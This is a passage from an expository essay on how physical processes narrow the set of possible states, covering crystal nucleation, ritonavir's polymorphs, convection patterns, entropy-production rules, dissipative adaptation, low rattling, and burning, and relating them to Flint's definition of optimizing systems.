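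In *Cluster Incorporation and Critical Nucleus Size in Crystal Growth*, Katsuno, Sato and Suzuki (2026) filmed the process with plastic spheres half a micrometre across, which settle on glass and form flat crystals. In one sequence, a group of four spheres joined a larger crystal and left it 11 seconds later. Gains and losses were almost equally common, as expected so close to equilibrium. The critical nucleus had about 39 ± 22 spheres. Groups of up to ten spheres joined or left together, whereas in classical theory crystals grow one particle at a time. The theory may therefore oversimplify how crystals grow, even where it predicts the critical size correctly.

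Each molecule interacts only with the neighbours it touches, and the strength of its bonds to them determines how long it stays attached. Crystal growth therefore requires no plan of the lattice. The crystal also stores no record of failed attachments, so a molecule may attach in the same wrong position many times.

### What freezing leaves undetermined

Even a perfect ice crystal has many microstates that differ in where the hydrogen atoms sit, as well as in how the atoms vibrate. Each oxygen atom has four oxygen neighbours, and one hydrogen lies on the line between it and each neighbour, nearer to one of the two oxygens than the other. Since each molecule is H₂O, exactly two of the four hydrogens around any oxygen must be nearer to it than to its neighbours. Many arrangements satisfy this rule, and in 1935 the chemist Linus Pauling estimated how many.

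*Calculation of the Residual Entropy of Ice Ih by Monte Carlo simulation* (2020) sets out his argument. A crystal of N molecules has 2N hydrogens with two possible positions each, which gives 2²ᴺ arrangements. Around any one oxygen there are 16 possibilities, and only 6 of them have two hydrogens near and two far. Treating the oxygens as independent, the number of permitted arrangements is

W = 2²ᴺ × (6/16)ᴺ = (3/2)ᴺ

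That is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits per molecule. Measurements had already shown that very cold ice keeps some entropy, and Pauling's figure came very close to the measured one, according to *Spin Ice* (2009). The oxygens are not quite independent, because closed loops in the lattice link them. Lars Onsager and a colleague later proved that the true value cannot be lower than Pauling's. *New physics in frustrated magnets* (2013) puts the error in Pauling's figure at 1–2%.

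Researchers generally expect ice in true equilibrium near absolute zero to have ordered hydrogens, according to *Configurational entropy of ice from thermodynamic integration* (2013). So the 0.58 bits are left over from warmer conditions, because the hydrogens stop rearranging before they reach the ordered state.

A glass is a more extreme case. If a liquid cools so fast that its molecules slow down before a nucleus forms, it solidifies with much the same disordered arrangement it had as a liquid. Whitelam and Jack point out that the structure that forms first need not be even a local minimum of free energy and may not relax to one within any experiment. The second law doesn't guarantee that a material reaches the state with the lowest free energy.

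Many substances also have several crystal forms, called polymorphs, in which the same molecules pack differently. Most drugs do, according to *Salts of Therapeutic Agents*. At a given temperature and pressure, one form is the most stable, but the others can last indefinitely. Diamond, for example, lasts even though it is less stable than graphite at everyday temperatures and pressures. A less stable form often crystallizes first because it forms more easily, a tendency known as Ostwald's rule.

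### The drug that changed its crystal form

Abbott Laboratories discovered the HIV drug ritonavir in late 1992 and won US approval for it in March 1996. Its chemists knew of only one crystal form, although they had looked for others. The capsules contained a nearly saturated solution of the drug. *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs on the Late Stages* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000) recounts that many batches began to fail a dissolution test in early 1998. Ritonavir was crystallizing inside the capsules in an unknown form. In mixtures of alcohol and water, this Form II was only about a quarter to a sixth as soluble as the original, Form I, so a solution nearly saturated with Form I contained far more ritonavir than could stay dissolved once Form II appeared.

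Within days of samples reaching Abbott's laboratories, every batch made there came out as Form II, and the same thing soon happened at its factory in Italy. The company had to withdraw the capsules, which left tens of thousands of AIDS patients without medication and lost it over $250 million in sales, according to *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015). Abbott's officials said they had first tried to eliminate Form II and then turned to "figuring out how to live in a Form II world". Regulators approved a new formulation in 1999.

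Form II is more stable because its molecules form a fuller set of hydrogen bonds, but to do so they must take up a shape that is rare in solution, which is probably why it had never appeared before. Nobody knows for certain how the first crystal formed. Most likely, ritonavir broke down into a by-product with a similar shape, which crystallized and served as a seed, a small crystal on which more material can grow. A seed removes the need to cross the nucleation barrier. Once Form II existed, as little as one part per million was enough to turn a solution into Form II.

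Chemburkar and colleagues also tested whether the dissolved drug retained any trace of its earlier crystal form. They dissolved Form II completely, kept the solution sealed against contamination, and added seeds of Form I. Only Form I crystallized, so the earlier form's influence had come from stray crystals rather than from the dissolved molecules.

That result helped them recover the old form. They slowly dripped a hot solution of ritonavir into a liquid that dissolves it poorly and already contained a few Form I crystals. The first drops were small relative to the amount of Form I present, and the crystals they formed seeded the next ones. This worked with seeds making up as little as 0.5% of the drug, even in rooms contaminated with Form II and when the starting material was entirely Form II. The solvent also mattered. When they stirred Form I containing 1% of Form II for 21 hours, more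 than 90% of it became Form II in one solvent mixture, but it remained mostly Form I in another.

The conditions can even change which form is more stable. In *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that they ground ritonavir in a ball mill and could obtain either form by changing the solvent and the milling time. They found that the order of stability reverses in the mill and attributed this partly to the crystals' size and shape.

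Abbott might have had a warning if today's methods had existed. Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape*, calculated the possible crystal structures from the molecule alone and found that Form II was the most stable at room temperature. The calculated advantage over Form I was 1.6 kJ/mol, against 2–3 kJ/mol in experiments. This difference in stability is only about kT per molecule. They argue that the result would have prompted a wider search and a safer formulation. But they concede that researchers still model nucleation and growth poorly, so a calculation can rank the attractors but can't predict which one a particular batch will reach, or when.

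The difference between the forms is small when measured in bits. Molten ritonavir loses about 25 bits of entropy per molecule if it crystallizes as Form I and 28 if it crystallizes as Form II, based on the melting points and heats of fusion that Chemburkar and colleagues report. For a kilogram, that is at least 2 × 10²⁵ bits, which the molecules remove from the material by attaching, detaching and giving off heat. Specifying which of the two forms a whole batch takes adds at most one more bit, and a seed too small to see was enough to determine the form.

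## Convection cells and other structures kept up by a flow of energy

Convection cells last only while heat passes through them, whereas an ice crystal stays ordered after it has given off its heat. The standard example is Rayleigh–Bénard convection, which takes place in a shallow layer of fluid between two horizontal plates, the lower one warmer than the upper. If the fluid is water, which expands as it warms, the least dense water lies at the bottom. If a little of this water drifts upward, it enters cooler, denser water, and buoyancy pushes it further up. Viscosity resists this motion, and conduction works against it by cooling the rising water to the temperature of its surroundings, which removes the buoyancy.

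So it matters whether the water rises faster than it loses its heat. Let d be the depth of the layer, ΔT the temperature difference between the plates and g the acceleration due to gravity. For the fluid, let α be the fraction by which it expands per degree, ν its viscosity divided by its density, and κ the rate at which heat diffuses through it. Buoyancy acting against viscosity produces a speed of about gαΔT d²/ν, so a rising parcel crosses the layer in a time of about ν/(gαΔT d). Heat takes about d²/κ to diffuse the same distance. Dividing the second time by the first gives the Rayleigh number:

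Ra = gαΔT d³/(νκ)

These estimates leave out numerical factors, so motion between rigid plates that conduct heat well begins at Ra = 1,708 rather than at 1. In 1916 Lord Rayleigh solved an easier case, in which the fluid slips freely along both surfaces, and obtained about 658.

For water at 20 °C, α is 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ per kelvin, ν is 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s and κ is 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ m²/s. In a layer 5 mm deep, Ra is about 1,775 per kelvin of temperature difference, so convection begins when the lower plate is 0.96 K warmer than the upper one. Ra is proportional to the cube of the depth, so a layer half as deep would need eight times the temperature difference.

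The French physicist Henri Bénard had described convection cells in 1900, but his had a different cause. His fluid had an open surface, and John Pearson showed in 1958 that surface tension can drive cells in such a fluid, because cooler patches of the surface pull liquid toward them. Surface tension is the main cause of cells in thin layers of oil in an open pan.

### How rest becomes unstable

Just above the onset, a single number A can describe the flow. Its size is the speed at which the rolls of fluid turn, and its sign is the direction of rotation. In suitable units it obeys

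dA/dt = εA − A³

where ε is the fraction by which Ra exceeds its critical value. The first term is the net effect of buoyancy, viscosity and conduction. The second arises because the rolls carry warm water up and cool water down, which weakens the temperature gradient that drives them. van Hecke, Hohenberg and van Saarloos, in *Amplitude equations for pattern forming systems*, introduce a wider family of such equations, which also cover slow variations of a pattern from place to place.

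If ε is negative, both terms push A toward zero, and rest is the only attractor. If ε is positive, perfectly still water would stay still, but any small motion grows as exp(εt). Growth stops where the two terms cancel, at A = +√ε or A = −√ε. A small departure from either value shrinks at the rate 2ε, so both are attractors.

When the heating is 10% above the onset, ε = 0.1, and flows that start at A = 0.01 and A = 1 both end at 0.32. But a flow that starts at +0.000001 ends at +0.32 and one that starts at −0.000001 ends at −0.32, after about 130 units of time. The layer loses nearly all the information about its starting speed except the sign, and it magnifies the difference between these two starts about 300,000 times. Random molecular motion or a slight imperfection in a plate can determine the sign, much as a stray seed determined which form of ritonavir crystallized. Once the rolls reach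 full speed, only a disturbance large enough to carry A past zero will reverse them.

The same equation describes a ball that slides, against heavy friction, over a landscape of height

V = −εA²/2 + A⁴/4

Below the onset, V has one minimum, at the state of rest. Above it, V has two minima, forming a double well like the one that stores a bit of memory. V is a Lyapunov function, so it can only decrease as the system settles. *The derivation and application of convective pattern equations* (Ma, 2018) derives a fuller equation for patterns that vary across the layer and finds a Lyapunov function for that too. Near the onset, then, there is a quantity that convection can only decrease as it settles, which raises the question of whether every driven system has such a quantity and, if so, what it is.

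### A family of stable patterns

The two directions of rotation are only part of what the heating leaves open. Rolls of many widths can grow. If q is π divided by the width of a roll, rolls grow from rest at the rate

ε − ξ²(q − q₀)²

where, between rigid plates, q₀ is 3.12/d and ξ is 0.385d. The fastest-growing rolls are therefore almost exactly as wide as the layer is deep. At 10% above the onset, rolls between 0.8 and 1.37 times as wide as the depth can grow, but not all of them last. The mathematician Wiktor Eckhaus showed in 1965 that the outer part of such a range is unstable. Rolls that are too narrow merge, and rolls that are too wide make room for new ones. The values of q that survive make up 1/√3, or 58%, of the range. For the 5 mm layer, that leaves widths from 4.4 to 5.9 mm.

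Suppose the layer fills a narrow ring-shaped channel 50 cm around. The rolls must come in pairs that turn in opposite directions, so the channel can hold any even number of rolls from 86 to 114. That makes 15 stable outcomes, or just under 4 bits, not counting the pattern's position around the ring. The starting state determines which outcome the channel settles into, just as it determines the number of twists in the ring of oscillators.

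In a wide layer, rolls can also bend, or a second set can grow across the first. Friedrich Busse and his colleagues worked out which straight rolls withstand all these disturbances. On a plot of roll width against Rayleigh number, the stable rolls fill a closed region called the Busse balloon. The review *Pattern formation outside of equilibrium* (Cross and Hohenberg, 1993) treats such stability balloons as part of the general theory of patterns.

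When several patterns are stable, the fluid's history determines which one it settles into. *Extreme multiplicity in cylindrical Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (2009) describes simulations of one small cylinder. Fluid that started with four rolls kept them at Rayleigh numbers from 5,000 to 35,000, and fluid that started with three kept them from 3,000 to 24,000. Between 5,000 and 24,000, then, the same cylinder, heated in the same way, can hold either pattern. At 25,000, the original three-roll starting state evolved toward two rolls, but a three-roll flow taken from a run at 20,000 kept its three rolls.

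The shape of a pattern can also depend on the initial motion. *Pattern Formation in Rayleigh Benard Convection* (2011) analyses a case in which rolls and rectangular cells are both stable. The initial motion is a mixture of two basic patterns, and an angle gives their proportions. Starting angles within a sector of 126.87° are attracted to rolls, and those within a sector of 53.13° to rectangles. If every angle is equally likely, rolls form about 70% of the time.

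Walls also affect the pattern. In an experiment with concentric rolls in a round container, *Wave-number Selection by Target Patterns and Side Walls in Rayleigh-Benard Convection* found that the centre, the side wall and the region between them each tended to produce a different roll width. Together, these effects made the rolls narrowest about two thirds of the way out from the centre. Each parcel of water responds to the pressure, temperature and motion around it, without storing the pattern or comparing itself with it. The wall's influence reaches the middle by passing from one roll to the next.

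### Prigogine's dissipative structures and their running costs

Ilya Prigogine, a Belgian physical chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1977, called these patterns dissipative structures. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*, he chose the name to stress that they exist only together with their environment.

Convecting water has to keep exporting entropy, whereas water freezing into a crystal stops once it is solid. With a temperature difference of 1 K across the 5 mm layer, conduction alone carries about 120 watts through each square metre. This heat enters at the warmer plate and leaves at the cooler one, so it takes out more entropy than it brought in. The net export per square metre is 1.4 × 10⁻³ J/K per second, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second. In a steady state the entropy inside the layer is constant, so the net export equals what the layer produces. Once both plates reach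 the same temperature, conduction evens out the water's temperature within about a minute, viscosity stops the rolls, and the pattern disappears.

A dissipative structure needs a flow of energy, but the size of that flow is a poor guide to how much order it maintains. A layer just below the onset of convection exports almost as much entropy as the layer with rolls, yet it has no pattern. Most of the dissipation comes from heat flowing from warm to cold, which would happen without the rolls. Keeping the rolls moving takes very little energy. Buoyancy turns a fraction gαd/c of the heat they carry into motion, where c is the heat capacity of a kilogram of water, and friction turns that motion back into heat. For the 5 mm layer, the fraction is 2.4 billionths.

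### Whether driven systems minimize or maximize dissipation

A liquid freezes only if freezing lowers its free energy. Many researchers have looked for a similar rule for systems that a flow of energy keeps away from equilibrium. If every such system minimized its dissipation, for example, one could predict its target set without following its motion, and it would seem natural to say it has a goal.

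Prigogine proved a rule of this kind for systems close to equilibrium. Several forces X₁, X₂ and so on, such as differences in temperature or concentration, drive flows J₁, J₂ and so on. Close to equilibrium each flow is proportional to the forces:

J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂  and  J₂ = L₂₁X₁ + L₂₂X₂

Lars Onsager had shown that L₁₂ = L₂₁. The entropy production, σ = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂, is therefore

σ = L₁₁X₁² + 2L₁₂X₁X₂ + L₂₂X₂²

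With X₁ fixed and X₂ free, the slope of σ with respect to X₂ is 2(L₁₂X₁ + L₂₂X₂), which equals 2J₂. So σ is lowest exactly where the second flow, J₂, is zero, which is the steady state.

For instance, heating one end of a sealed tube that holds a mixture of two gases creates a temperature difference X₁, which makes the gases separate until the concentration difference X₂ is large enough to stop any further flow of matter. If the coefficients are L₁₁ = 2 and L₁₂ = L₂₂ = 1, and X₁ = 1 in suitable units, the rate of entropy production σ starts at 2 when the gases are mixed and falls to 1 when X₂ reaches −1.

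The proof holds only if flows are proportional to forces, and convection breaks that condition because moving water carries heat. Convection also shows why the general question has no single answer, since the same instability can look like a step toward maximum or minimum dissipation depending on how the apparatus is heated. Suppose rolls carry 20% more heat than conduction would at the same temperature difference. If the plates are held at fixed temperatures, the rolls raise entropy production by 20%. If a heater supplies a fixed flow of heat instead, the rolls reduce the temperature difference, and entropy production falls by about 17%.

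Prigogine also sought a rule that would hold far from equilibrium. In 1979, he and Grégoire Nicolis claimed that a quantity called the excess entropy is a Lyapunov function around any nonequilibrium steady state. *The "Excess Entropy" around Nonequilibrum Steady States* refuted this with a simple counterexample. According to *The world beyond physics* (2022), the physicist P. W. Anderson also complained that there was no theory of dissipative structures far from equilibrium.

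More recent work tests such rules on networks of states with fixed rates of jumping between them. *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production* (Ray and Boyd, 2025) compares the steady state of each network with the probability distribution that would produce the least entropy. The two coincide only if every state contributes entropy at the same rate, which is rarely the case. Maximum entropy production does worse as a rule for these networks, because entropy production is infinite when a reachable state has zero probability, and no steady state gives a reachable state zero probability. This doesn't rule out the version in which a fluid settles into whichever steady flow dissipates most, but that version has trouble explaining why a fluid in a cylinder can keep either three or four rolls, depending on its history.

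Ray and Boyd found that the steady states of large, dense networks, in which most pairs of states connect directly, produced close to the least possible entropy. The largest networks they simulated produced only about 10% more than this minimum. They suggested that such networks may organize themselves to use energy efficiently. Calvert (2026), in *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks*, proved that dense networks don't always come close to the minimum. In one family of dense networks with N states, where the energy of the i-th state is 2 log i, the expected entropy production exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows like N/log N. So Ray and Boyd's result depends on how the energies in their networks vary.

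### Landauer's blowtorch

Rolf Landauer (1975) raised a more basic objection. In a system with two locally stable states, one can change how readily the system passes between them without changing anything near either state. So no quantity that describes only the neighbourhoods of the two states, including the dissipation there, can determine which is more likely.

His example became known as the blowtorch. A particle in a double well with equal valleys, each 10 kT deep, spends half its time in each valley when the temperature is uniform. Suppose the upper half of the left slope is heated to twice the temperature, while both valley floors stay as they were. The kicks that lift the particle are stronger on the hot half, so in units of the local kT that half of the climb drops from 5 to 2.5. The whole climb from the left is now 7.5, while the climb from the right is still 10. This makes the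 particle e²·⁵, or about 12, times as likely to be in the right valley as in the left.

Maes and Netočný (2012), in *Heat bounds and the blowtorch theorem*, turned this into a theorem for systems that jump among a finite number of states at a single temperature. In their three-state example, the states form a ring, and each clockwise step releases 2 kT of heat while the reverse step absorbs as much. If all three links are equally easy to cross, the states are equally likely. If the link between states 1 and 2 is almost impassable, state 1 becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as state 2. If the link between 3 and 1 is blocked instead, state 2 becomes about seven times as likely as state 1, although the heat released on each step is the same in all three cases. The most and least dissipative paths from one state to the other set bounds on the ratio of their probabilities, but where the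 ratio falls within those bounds depends on how easy the links are to cross.

At equilibrium, the heats around any closed loop add up to zero, so the total heat is the same along every path between two states. One can therefore rank ice against water, or one form of ritonavir against the other, by their free energies alone. The path still affects which form appears first, but in a driven system it also affects the long-run odds. Identifying the target set of a driven system may therefore require knowing the paths between the candidate states as well as the states themselves.

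### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England proposed a tendency that might hold more widely, which he calls dissipative adaptation. Suppose particles under a periodic external drive can stick together in many configurations, with energy barriers between them. A configuration that absorbs energy well from this particular drive can cross a high barrier. If it then sheds the energy as heat, it will have trouble crossing back. Many such steps could carry the system into configurations that look adapted to the drive. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) argues that driven systems should favour organized states that absorb and dissipate energy reliably, even without self-replication or natural selection.

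The argument starts from an exact relation. If a path from one configuration to another releases heat Q, then

P(path)/P(reversed path) = exp(Q/kT)

so a path that releases 20 kT is about 500 million times as likely as its reverse. But as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out, a path can be far likelier than its own reverse without being likelier than a different path from the same start. Suppose one route releases 20 kT but must first cross a barrier of 30 kT, and another releases only 2 kT across a barrier of 5 kT. Both satisfy the relation, yet the system takes the second route e²⁵ times as often, or about 70 billion times. England's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption about barriers, which is Landauer's point again.

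Simulations have given the idea partial support. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated a random network of chemical reactions in which only rare combinations of concentrations allowed strong driving. Over long times the network ended up in states of extreme driving more often than chance would explain. This shows that such adaptation can occur in a system built to allow it. It is less clear whether it explains much about real organisms, and *The world beyond physics* calls England's picture elegant but leaves that question open.

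### Low rattling

A later proposal from England and his colleagues depends on how erratically a system moves rather than how much it dissipates. It is modeled on a particle in a liquid that is hot in some places and cold in others. Heat jostles the particle more in the hot places, so it leaves them sooner and collects in the cold ones. The chance of finding the particle at a given place is proportional to 1/D, where D is the strength of the jostling there.

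Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021), in *Low rattling*, extended this from places to whole configurations. They start a system in a configuration, watch it briefly, and measure how widely and irregularly its parts move. The matrix C records the variances and covariances of these movements, and rattling is

R = ½ log det C

The predicted long-run probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−γR), where R is its rattling and γ is a constant near 1. Regular motion adds little to R, so a configuration can move vigorously and still have low rattling.

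They tested this with small robots, each made of three hinged links about 5 cm long. The arms don't touch the ground, so a robot on its own can't go anywhere, but several robots inside a ring push one another about. In every run, the arms first moved randomly for two minutes, then in a fixed pattern for ten. Three robots soon fell into repeating "dances" and occasionally jumped from one dance to another. More than 99% of the probability lay in 0.1% of the accessible configurations, which is at least 9.8 bits narrower than an even spread over all of them. The robots did not use sensors to find these configurations, and the radio that kept their arms in time was not part of any feedback.

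The arm pattern determined which configurations survived, and two different patterns gave largely separate sets. When the experimenters switched between the two at random, the robots favoured configurations that were stable under both, in line with the formula

1/p(A+B) ∝ 1/p(A) + 1/p(B)

For example, a configuration with a probability of 0.1 under both patterns would be about 50 times as likely under the mixture as one with a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.001 under B. Random arm movements made the dances less stable, and with enough of them the order disappeared.

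Low rattling can't be a universal law, because Landauer's objection also applies to it. A state's probability, the fraction of time the system spends in it, is proportional to how often the system visits it multiplied by how long each visit lasts. Rattling captures only the length of the visits. Calvert and Randall (2025), in *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses*, give a formula for how well rattling predicts probability. Let r be the spread of the visit frequencies divided by the spread of the leaving rates, both on a logarithmic scale. If r is 0.2, the correlation between rattling and the negative logarithm of probability is at least 0.98, whatever the pattern of visits. If r is large, almost any correlation is possible.

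In one example, two particles move clockwise around a ring of sites. A particle with y empty sites in front of it jumps at the rate αʸ. For a large ring, the correlation is about +0.97 if α is above 1, as the rule predicts, and −0.97 if α is below 1. The rule still gets the likeliest states right when α is below 1, because the particles spend nearly all their time one right behind the other, and those are the states they leave most slowly. The correlation is negative because the rule fails on the many rare states, which count equally.

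Calvert proved in 2026 that rattling predicts the probabilities with vanishing error in large networks that are both dense and disordered. Every state in such a network has so many random links into it that the system visits all states about equally often, and only the lengths of the visits differ. The result holds even when the network keeps producing a lot of entropy. It doesn't cover a layer of water, because the water can pass directly only to states very close to its present one. Predicting whether a cylinder will settle into three rolls or four therefore still requires its equations of motion and its history.

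## Fire, and how narrowing depends on the description

Two books printed on the same paper with the same ink burn to heaps of ash that nobody could tell apart. If we describe books by the text in them, the fire takes a huge number of possible starting states to a single final one. But it also turns solid paper into hot gas, smoke and light, which have far more possible microstates than the paper had.

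Both statements are true, because the total uncertainty has two parts. If every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, then

H(microstate) = H(macrostate) + H(microstate | macrostate)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in. The second is the average uncertainty about the exact state once we know the macrostate. A process can reduce the first term while increasing the second by far more.

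Suppose a drop of ink falls into one of 16 equal compartments in a tank of water, and nobody knows which. Someone then lifts out the partitions. The ink spreads evenly, and the tank ends up looking the same whichever compartment the ink started in, so the 4 bits of uncertainty about the compartment disappear. Landauer's bound requires no heat here, because the total entropy has gone up. Each ink molecule can now be anywhere in the tank instead of in one compartment, which adds 4 bits of entropy per molecule.

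### What burning a book narrows

A thick book weighing a kilogram might contain 1.2 million characters. At 8 bits each, that is roughly 10 million bits of text, or fewer if one allows for the regularities of English. Burning a kilogram of paper releases about 16 million joules. When this heat reaches surroundings at 300 K, their entropy rises by

16,000,000 J / 300 K ≈ 53,000 J/K

One bit is k ln 2, or 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K, so the increase is about 5.6 × 10²⁷ bits. The fire adds more than 10²⁰ bits of entropy to the surroundings for each bit of text it makes unreadable.

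The atoms of the paper spread out too. Paper is mostly cellulose, a chain of identical units. For each unit that burns, six molecules of oxygen enter the flame and eleven molecules of gas leave it, six of carbon dioxide and five of water vapour. Standard entropy tables imply that these gases, cooled to room temperature, have about 5,000 J/K more entropy per kilogram of paper than the paper and oxygen had. That adds another 5 × 10²⁶ bits.

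When a kilogram of paper burns to a little ash, the entropy of what is in the grate falls because most of the atoms have gone up the chimney. Water leaking from a bucket likewise lowers the entropy of the bucket's contents without making them more orderly.

### Where the text goes

The laws of physics preserve the information in a burned book, though nobody can read the text from the smoke. Quantum processes are unitary, which means they are reversible in principle and never take two different starting states to the same final state. This is the quantum counterpart of Liouville's theorem.

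*On burning a lump of coal* (Alonso-Serrano and Visser, 2015) calculates the entropy carried by the light from something burning in an ideal furnace, whether it is coal or an encyclopaedia. A photon of energy E that leaves a furnace at temperature T transfers an entropy of E/T. The average photon has an energy of 2.70 kT, so it carries 2.70/ln 2, or 3.9 bits, with a standard deviation of 2.5 bits. The entropy arises because an observer records only the spectrum and ignores the correlations between photons, which contain an equal amount of information. Alonso-Serrano and Visser stress that the entropy depends on what the observer knows about where the photon came from and chooses to measure, so it is not an intrinsic property of the photon.

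If all the heat from the book eventually left as radiation at 300 K, about 1.4 × 10²⁷ photons would carry it. A thought experiment in *String Physics and Black Holes* illustrates how hard it would be to recover a text from them. A laser sends a message, as a series of pulses, into a lump of coal at absolute zero. The coal warms up and then radiates until it is back at absolute zero. It now contains no information, so the message must be in correlations between photons emitted at widely separated times. Examining a small portion of the light reveals nothing about the message.

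*Correlations in Hawking radiation and the infall problem* (2011) uses a numerical model of burning paper to follow the intermediate stages. At first, many photons are entangled (correlated in a quantum way) with the atoms that emitted them, so the entanglement between the radiation and the remaining paper grows. Later those atoms leave too, in the ash, which the model counts as part of the radiation. The entanglement starts to fall after about half the paper has burned, and it reaches zero when no paper is left. By then, all the information is in correlations among the products.

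A fire therefore doesn't narrow the set of possible exact states. It moves the information in the text from variables that people can read into correlations that they have no practical way to measure.

### Bombs, black holes and the end of the universe

The nuclear bomb that Flint proposed as a counterexample is similar to a fire. In the discussion under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Flint remarked that the bomb drives objects into a high-entropy configuration, which is perhaps not a small part of the state space. Another commenter replied that being a large part of the state space is basically what "high entropy" means. That is right if one counts microstates, but it is also reasonable to describe a town by its buildings. If a town has 1,000 buildings, and each could equally well be any of 16 kinds, such as a house, a school or a shop, this description takes 4,000 bits.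 After the bomb, every plot contains rubble, so the same description takes no bits.

The gap between the two descriptions is enormous for a black hole. Seen from outside, a black hole that has settled down has only a mass, a spin and an electric charge, whatever fell in to make it. But by the standard formula, in which entropy is proportional to the area of the horizon, a black hole with the mass of the Sun has about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits of entropy. The Sun itself has very roughly 10⁵⁸ bits. So if the Sun could become a black hole, three numbers would be enough to describe it from outside, while its entropy would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹. Physicists often make the comparison with fire, and *Entropy budget for Hawking evaporation* (2017) starts from the entropy of ordinary burning to study how black holes evaporate.

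Flint was counting microstates when he excluded the universe as a whole, and a reader of his essay pointed out that counting macrostates leads to the opposite conclusion. The universe could pass through a vast number of macrostates on its way to equilibrium, but it ends in something like a single one, a thin gas at a uniform temperature. By that count, it is an extremely powerful but extraordinarily slow optimizer.

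The drift toward equilibrium is also a problem for Flint's other examples. If builders and their materials were in a sealed chamber, the power would eventually run out, the house would decay, and only a uniform gas would remain. *The ground of optimization* suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the system to tend toward its target set only until some time T. *Defining optimization* makes the related point that optimization can only be temporary in an ergodic system, where every trajectory eventually spreads over the whole state space.

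### Confined, but no narrower than before

How much the state of Flint's billiard table narrows depends on whether the description includes velocity. If 16 balls are on a table 2.5 metres long and 1.25 metres wide, recording each ball's position to the nearest centimetre takes about 15 bits. The positions are as uncertain when the balls stop as when they were moving, because the cushions confine the balls without narrowing their positions. If each velocity component lies between −2 and 2 metres per second, recording velocity to the nearest centimetre per second takes another 17 bits per ball. Friction removes all 17 bits by bringing the balls to rest.

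When a reader proposed "all balls stationary" as the target set, Flint agreed that the table would then qualify as an optimizing system, as a ball rolling down a hill does. A 170-gram ball that slows to a stop from 1 metre per second adds about 3 × 10¹⁹ bits of entropy to the cloth and the air, far more than those 17 bits.

The capped bottle example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was criticizing definitions that say a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would have without the system. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with a cap on, so the cap would count as an optimizer. Filan's liver would also count as an optimizer of his bank balance, because he could earn nothing without it. He thought a better definition would refer to a system's internal workings, and Wentworth wants a proof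 of the conjecture to do the same.

Definitions of this type compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, whereas narrowing compares the end of a process with its beginning. If a molecule of water vapour escapes from a one-litre bottle into a room of 33 cubic metres, it has 33,000 times as much space, so the uncertainty in its position grows by 15 bits. The bottle's cap prevents this increase but doesn't remove any of the initial uncertainty.

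One reader objected that Flint had reached the right verdict on the bottle by defining the basin too narrowly. If the basin also included states with water outside the bottle, and the cap let molecules in but not out, all the water in the room would eventually collect in the bottle. Such a cap would narrow the state space by up to 15 bits per molecule. But the second law rules out a cap that does this unaided, because collecting each molecule would require releasing at least 15 kT ln 2 of heat. With an ordinary cap, water outside the bottle stays outside, however the basin is defined.

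### Whether every process narrows something

Several readers of Flint's essay worried that almost anything could pass his test under a suitable description. For example, knives become blunt from a wide range of starting conditions, leaves turn yellow, and a departing rocket gets further from Earth. *Defining optimization* mentions the extreme case, in which one declares whatever exact outcome occurred to be the target.

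The trick works even on a process that loses no information. Suppose each of 16 equally likely states leads to a different one of 16 other states, so that the uncertainty stays at 4 bits. If each starting state has its own macrostate and all the final states share one, the uncertainty about the macrostate falls from 4 bits to zero. Another reader made the objection by adding dummy variables. If we attach 1,000 imaginary switches to any system and stipulate that they all go to zero after the first step, the system seems to lose another 1,000 bits.

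One reply is that some variables describe a system much better than others. Physicists use temperature, pressure and chemical composition because instruments can measure them, they change slowly compared with the motion of molecules, and their present values are usually enough to predict their later ones. Tea at 60 degrees cools along much the same curve whatever its individual molecules are doing. The contrived macrostates do not meet these criteria. Sorting the 16 starting states from the 16 final ones would require first working out where the process leads, and knowing that the system is in the shared macrostate does not help predict what it does next.

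The imaginary switches fail for a simpler reason. Resetting them releases no heat, whereas Landauer's bound requires resetting a real switch from an unknown position to release some. Flint's rule also excludes the imaginary switches, since he insists on analysing even a computer program as a physical machine.

However, the reply doesn't single out one correct description. The reader who proposed the dummy variables suggested choosing the simplest description, but doubted that this would make different observers agree. Ash passes all the tests in the reply, because its composition is easy to measure, changes little, and allows useful predictions, such as that the heap will not catch fire again. The temperature and composition of the air above the fire also pass. So a fire narrows the state space under one good description and widens it under another. Anyone who counts bits of narrowing should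 therefore choose the description before seeing where the process leads, and keep to it throughout.

### Crystals, convection cells and ash compared

Of the three opening examples, only crystallization removes a large amount of entropy from the matter it orders. A kilogram of water that freezes at −10 °C loses about 1.2 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy. The ions in salt water also lose entropy when they join a lattice and can no longer move freely, although the water that evaporates gains entropy.

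Convection narrows the speed and pattern of the large-scale flow but leaves the entropy of the fluid almost unchanged. In the 5 mm layer of water, just above the onset, the rolls move at about a tenth of a millimetre per second. If all that motion turned into heat, the entropy of the water would rise by only about 2 × 10¹² bits per kilogram. Keeping the bottom of the layer 1 K warmer than the top lowers the entropy by much more, about 2 × 10²⁰ bits per kilogram compared with water at a uniform temperature, but it does so even when there are no rolls.

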